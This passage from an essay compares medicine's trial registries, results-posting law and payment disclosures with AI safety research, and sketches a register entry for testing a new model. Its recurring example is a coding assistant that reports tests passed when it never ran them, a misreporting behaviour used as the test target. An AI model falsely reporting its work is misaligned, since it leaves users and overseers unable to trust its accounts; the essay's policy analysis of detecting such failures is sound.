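Researchers also didn't always stick to their plans. *Reporting bias in clinical trials* (Mitra-Majumdar and Kesselheim, 2022) describes a project called COMPare, which checked 67 trials in five top journals. The protocol, the registry and the article all listed the same outcomes in only nine of them. The test was strict, since a change to one minor outcome was enough to fail. But only two of the five journals, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*, agreed to publish corrections.

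*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the most striking evidence that registration changes results. It examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements that a US government institute funded. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8 percent) did. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on another heart-related measure, which the trial researchers could have presented as the main result if they hadn't already named one.

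The study is weaker evidence than it looks. All of the later trials were registered before publication and none of the earlier ones were, so we can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000, such as a shortage of promising drugs. Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations and thought registration fitted best. But their table shows that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year the US registry opened. Many must therefore have registered partway through, which limits how much registration could have constrained their design.

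The newer antidepressants offer a smaller but cleaner comparison. Turner and colleagues' 2022 study lists 30 trials, 22 of which have a registry number. Companies published something about all 22, though two appeared only in the misleading combined analysis. Companies published only two of the eight trials without a registry number.

Registration may not be why registered trials were published more often. The unregistered trials were probably older, and a company that intends to publish has more reason to register. Trials of the newer drugs were also about three times as large as trials of the older ones, and a large trial is harder to leave unpublished. Still, lack of registration was a good predictor that a trial would go unpublished.

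### The duty to post results

Registration shows that a trial exists but not what it found. The same 2007 law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), therefore requires sponsors to post results on the government's website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. They must do so whether or not a journal accepts the paper. The FDA can fine violators more than $10,000 a day. The detailed rules did not take effect until 2017, and the first results under them were due in January 2018.

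*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found 4,209 trials with results due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 41 percent of them on time and 64 percent overall. The median delay was 59 days past the deadline.

After adjusting for other features of the trials, DeVito and colleagues found that a company's odds of reporting results on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31 percent reported on time. Sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. A survey cited in *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* found that only 35 percent of academic organisations had a policy on reporting results. Much of the missing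 evidence therefore seems to come from disorganisation, though DeVito and colleagues didn't test whether disappointing results were more likely to be missing.

When the FDA announced reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing trial results (FDA, 2026), then commissioner Marty Makary said firms were suppressing unfavourable results "far too often". The agency found that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results posted. That is lower than the 36 percent in 2019, but the two counts used different methods. The FDA didn't say how many of the missing results were unfavourable.

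The agency has hardly used its powers. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021, and the FDA's public list, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, shows no fine against any of the eight recipients. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October 2026. In Europe, the medicines regulator has also begun to enforce its own rules, sooner than campaigners expected, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026).

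Outsiders have done some of the work instead. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, called for public audits, and the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford now runs one. Because the FDA doesn't publish compliance figures, the institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* lists overdue trials by sponsor. It also calculates the fines the government could have imposed, which had passed $5 billion by 2021. The institute doesn't need the companies' help, because each trial's registry entry shows when its results are due.

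The legal duty to post results probably matters even with weak enforcement. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a study of trials of one class of diabetes drug, found that sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials the law covered, but for only 177 of the 687 other completed trials, about a quarter. The law covers particular kinds of trial, so some of this gap would exist anyway.

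Sponsors also comply well when the regulator requires a study as part of a drug's approval. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (RAPS, 2026) reports that companies completed the required follow-up studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and made most of the results public.

### Payments to doctors

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, a 2010 US law, requires drug and device companies to report what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals, from lunches to research grants. The government has published the records since 2014 in a searchable database called Open Payments. Because the companies do the reporting and can be fined for omissions, the record doesn't depend on a doctor's memory or sense of what counts as a conflict.

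Reporters and researchers can therefore check what authors declare. In 2018 the *New York Times* and ProPublica used the database to show that José Baselga, chief medical officer of the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, had not disclosed millions of dollars in company payments in many of his papers. He resigned within days of the report.

Publishing the payments hasn't stopped them. The yearly total, which includes research funding, has grown since the database opened, passing $12 billion in 2023. The database doesn't record whether a sponsor could change a paper, and the law exempts doctors employed by the company paying them.

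### What AI safety research lacks

A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA has seen its trials, but no US agency has that power over AI models. The closest equivalent is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise to send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models. California's SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But the AI company writes these documents and, unlike a drug company, chooses which tests to mention.

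Safety research also seldom has a fixed protocol. The researcher in the coding example may have noticed a false test report while looking for something else, tried variations for a week, and only then settled on 300 tasks. Requiring her to register a plan before she saw the first odd log would have been pointless. Medicine has the same difficulty with exploratory work. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the 500,000 studies in the registry, including early-stage drug trials, are exempt from the legal duty to report. Registration suits tests that a company plans in advance and uses to make a decision, such as the checks before a model's release.

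The deadlines would have to be shorter. By the time a one-year limit expired, the company might have replaced the coding assistant twice. This difference is easier to fix than the others, because running 300 tasks takes days, while a clinical trial can take years.

Medicine's register lets some sponsors delay posting results while the trial itself stays public. DeVito and colleagues set aside 666 trials whose sponsors had certificates allowing this, mostly for products that regulators hadn't yet approved. Some AI findings are dangerous to release, which is rarely true of drug trial results. An AI company could likewise register that it had tested for a weakness and withhold the prompts until engineers had fixed it, although in a few cases even the topic might reveal too much.

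The hardest difference to overcome is that one AI company can be the employer, the funder and the subject of the research. The journal editors' threat in 2001 worked on people outside the company, who wanted to publish and could refuse to sign a sponsor's contract, but an AI company's employees have already signed theirs. If NeurIPS and ICML refused any paper that an employer could have blocked, they would lose nearly all company research, including unflattering findings, and the companies would post it on their own websites. The editors had the stronger position because medical sponsors needed the journals, but AI companies don't depend on conferences in the same way.

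Conferences could still copy the part of the statement on the sponsor's role by requiring a sentence on whether an employer reviewed the paper or asked for changes to the results. Like medical authors' signatures, this disclosure would depend on the authors' honesty.

A public record of payments would be easier to adopt in AI safety research. Companies would report the grants, consulting fees, shares and free computing power they give academics, which would reveal ties that researchers now leave out of their papers. But a direct copy of the American law would miss many dual affiliates because they are part-time company employees. An AI version would have to include anyone at a company who also holds a university post. Even then, it would do little about research by full-time staff, whose tie to the company is already obvious.

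### A register entry for a new model

Suppose the company in the coding example plans to release a new version of its assistant in March, and a register modelled on ClinicalTrials.gov exists. In January, before testing starts, it would file something like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version identifier, with the date the company stopped changing it |
| Question | How often does the assistant report that tests passed when it never ran them? |
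| Method | 300 coding tasks, with a hash of the exact prompts |
| Main measure | Share of the 300 tasks with a false report |
| Decision rule | Delay the release if the share exceeds 5 percent |
| People | Who runs the test, and who can change or stop the report |
| Report due | The day of release, or 60 days after the last run if that comes first |
| Status | Planned, running, reported, delayed with a reason, or stopped with a reason |

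The hash lets the company keep its prompts secret while proving later that it didn't swap them for easier ones. The decision rule may be the most valuable line, though most trial registries have no close equivalent. If the result is 6 percent and the company releases the model anyway, it has to explain why.

If the report never appears, readers will still learn that the company thought false test reports were worth checking, that the result is overdue, and who was responsible for it. They won't learn the 6 percent figure, but an outside team would know what to look for and could run its own 300 tasks on the released version. Customers could ask about the missing result before signing a contract.

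A register also limits how misleading the published record can be. Suppose the company registers 20 tests and reports 14, two of them unfavourable. Readers then know that the true share of unfavourable results is between 10 percent, if all six missing results are favourable, and 40 percent, if all six are unfavourable. At present, no one can work out even a range that wide.

A report may also be missing for an innocent reason, such as the company scrapping the version or the only person who understood the test leaving. So the status line needs a "stopped" option with a reason, and many stopped tests on one topic should worry readers more than a single one.

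A company could get around such a register in several ways. The easiest is to run the test before registering it. Nobody can secretly give a drug to 300 patients, because a trial needs hospitals and an ethics committee. But the company could run its 300 coding tasks in an afternoon, see 18 false reports, and either not register the test or register one that it expected to pass. It could also call the work debugging, which the register wouldn't cover, or test a version slightly different from the one it sells. Or it could register 200 vague tests, so that a few dozen missing reports would look normal.

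Limiting the register to tests that the company cites in a system card or uses to approve a release would deal with some of this. Such tests are few enough for outsiders to track, and a company couldn't claim credit for one it hadn't registered. Secret trial runs are harder to prevent. An embedded evaluator could compare the register with the company's computing logs, and staff who knew of an unregistered test could report it, though whistleblower law might not protect them. I expect a determined company would get away with some cheating, as some drug companies did. But sponsors that forget or lose interest, which seem to account for much of the trouble in medicine, would find it much harder to hide.

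Enforcement should be easier than in medicine, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, while the FDA has to watch thousands of sponsors, many of them hospitals with one or two trials. If a government didn't want to police these companies, a group like the one at Oxford could do much of the monitoring with a spreadsheet.

Independent researchers could use Registered Reports without any company's consent. Under this system, which Mitra-Majumdar and Kesselheim recommend, a journal reviews a study's design and promises to publish the study whatever the results. Machine learning researchers tried something similar at NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021. Registered Reports suit a professor who tests a company's AI assistant as an ordinary customer, but an employee would still need her company's permission to submit the results.

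### Other proposals and their costs

**Standard publication clauses.** In 2001, medical journal editors asked for contracts that guarantee access to data and the right to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard now sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations of AI models. A shared clause could give the company two or three weeks to request the removal of confidential details, treat silence as consent, and rule out a veto. Companies may share less data, such as logs, if they can't stop a paper, and some useful studies won't happen. Such clauses also wouldn't help employees, who aren't in a position to negotiate them.

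**A log of refused and altered papers.** Navaie's proposed public log of restrictions on hazardous material could be extended to all prepublication review. The company would publish yearly totals for papers that its reviewers approved unchanged, altered, delayed by more than 60 days or refused, with the broad reason for each. It would report papers about its own products separately. This would take little work, since the company presumably already tracks drafts through review, and it would provide figures that no AI company has published. However, managers might discourage work before there was a draft to count, and small totals could reveal which author had a paper refused.

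**Pooled funding.** Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, proposed in 2004 that drug companies pay a share of their revenue to a public institute that would commission trials from independent researchers. Italy does something like this on a small scale, through a 5 percent levy on drug companies' spending on promotion to doctors. In AI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint AI Safety Fund with philanthropic donors in 2023, initially worth more than $10 million.

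With a common fund, no single company can punish a researcher by ending her grant, though the companies as a group still might. But the fund doesn't give her access to company data. In 2018, charitable foundations paid for studies of Facebook through a project called Social Science One, while Facebook supplied the data, which arrived late. In 2021, Facebook admitted that one dataset it had given researchers omitted about half of its American users.

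**Independent review of redactions.** METR has reviewed redactions for Anthropic, but Anthropic chose the reviewer. Review would be stronger if the company couldn't dismiss the reviewer, who could be a government institute or an arbitrator both sides accept, and if the company had to explain what a rival or an attacker could do with the missing passage. Each additional reader of the full text adds a security risk, and an arbitrator who knows little about AI might accept whatever the company says is dangerous. Review would also slow publication unless there was a deadline for decisions.

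**AI companies could give a public body a confidential full report.** The EU's code and California's law already go partway. To be as useful as the FDA's files, the report would have to list every safety test of the model, including those the company stopped, with the results. The government would learn about problems too dangerous to publish, and the company wouldn't lose its secrets to competitors unless the files leaked. The public body would need staff who could understand the reports, and AI companies pay such people far more than governments do.

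Confidential files help the public only if someone eventually opens them. The FDA held the evidence on antidepressants for years before Turner and colleagues compared it with what journals had published. Public access to such files can also shrink. In June 2026 the lawyer Eva Temkin argued that the FDA was breaking its own regulations by publishing its letters refusing to approve drugs (RAPS, *Expert: FDA’s real-time release of CRLs may violate law*). By November the agency seemed to have paused the practice (Liu 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

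An AI version should therefore set the release date in advance, for instance two years after the company withdraws the model, with exceptions only for material that is still dangerous. AI companies replace their models so quickly that most commercial secrets in the report would be out of date by then. Customers who had relied on the model would get the facts too late to protect themselves, but researchers could count how many unfavourable findings the company had withheld.
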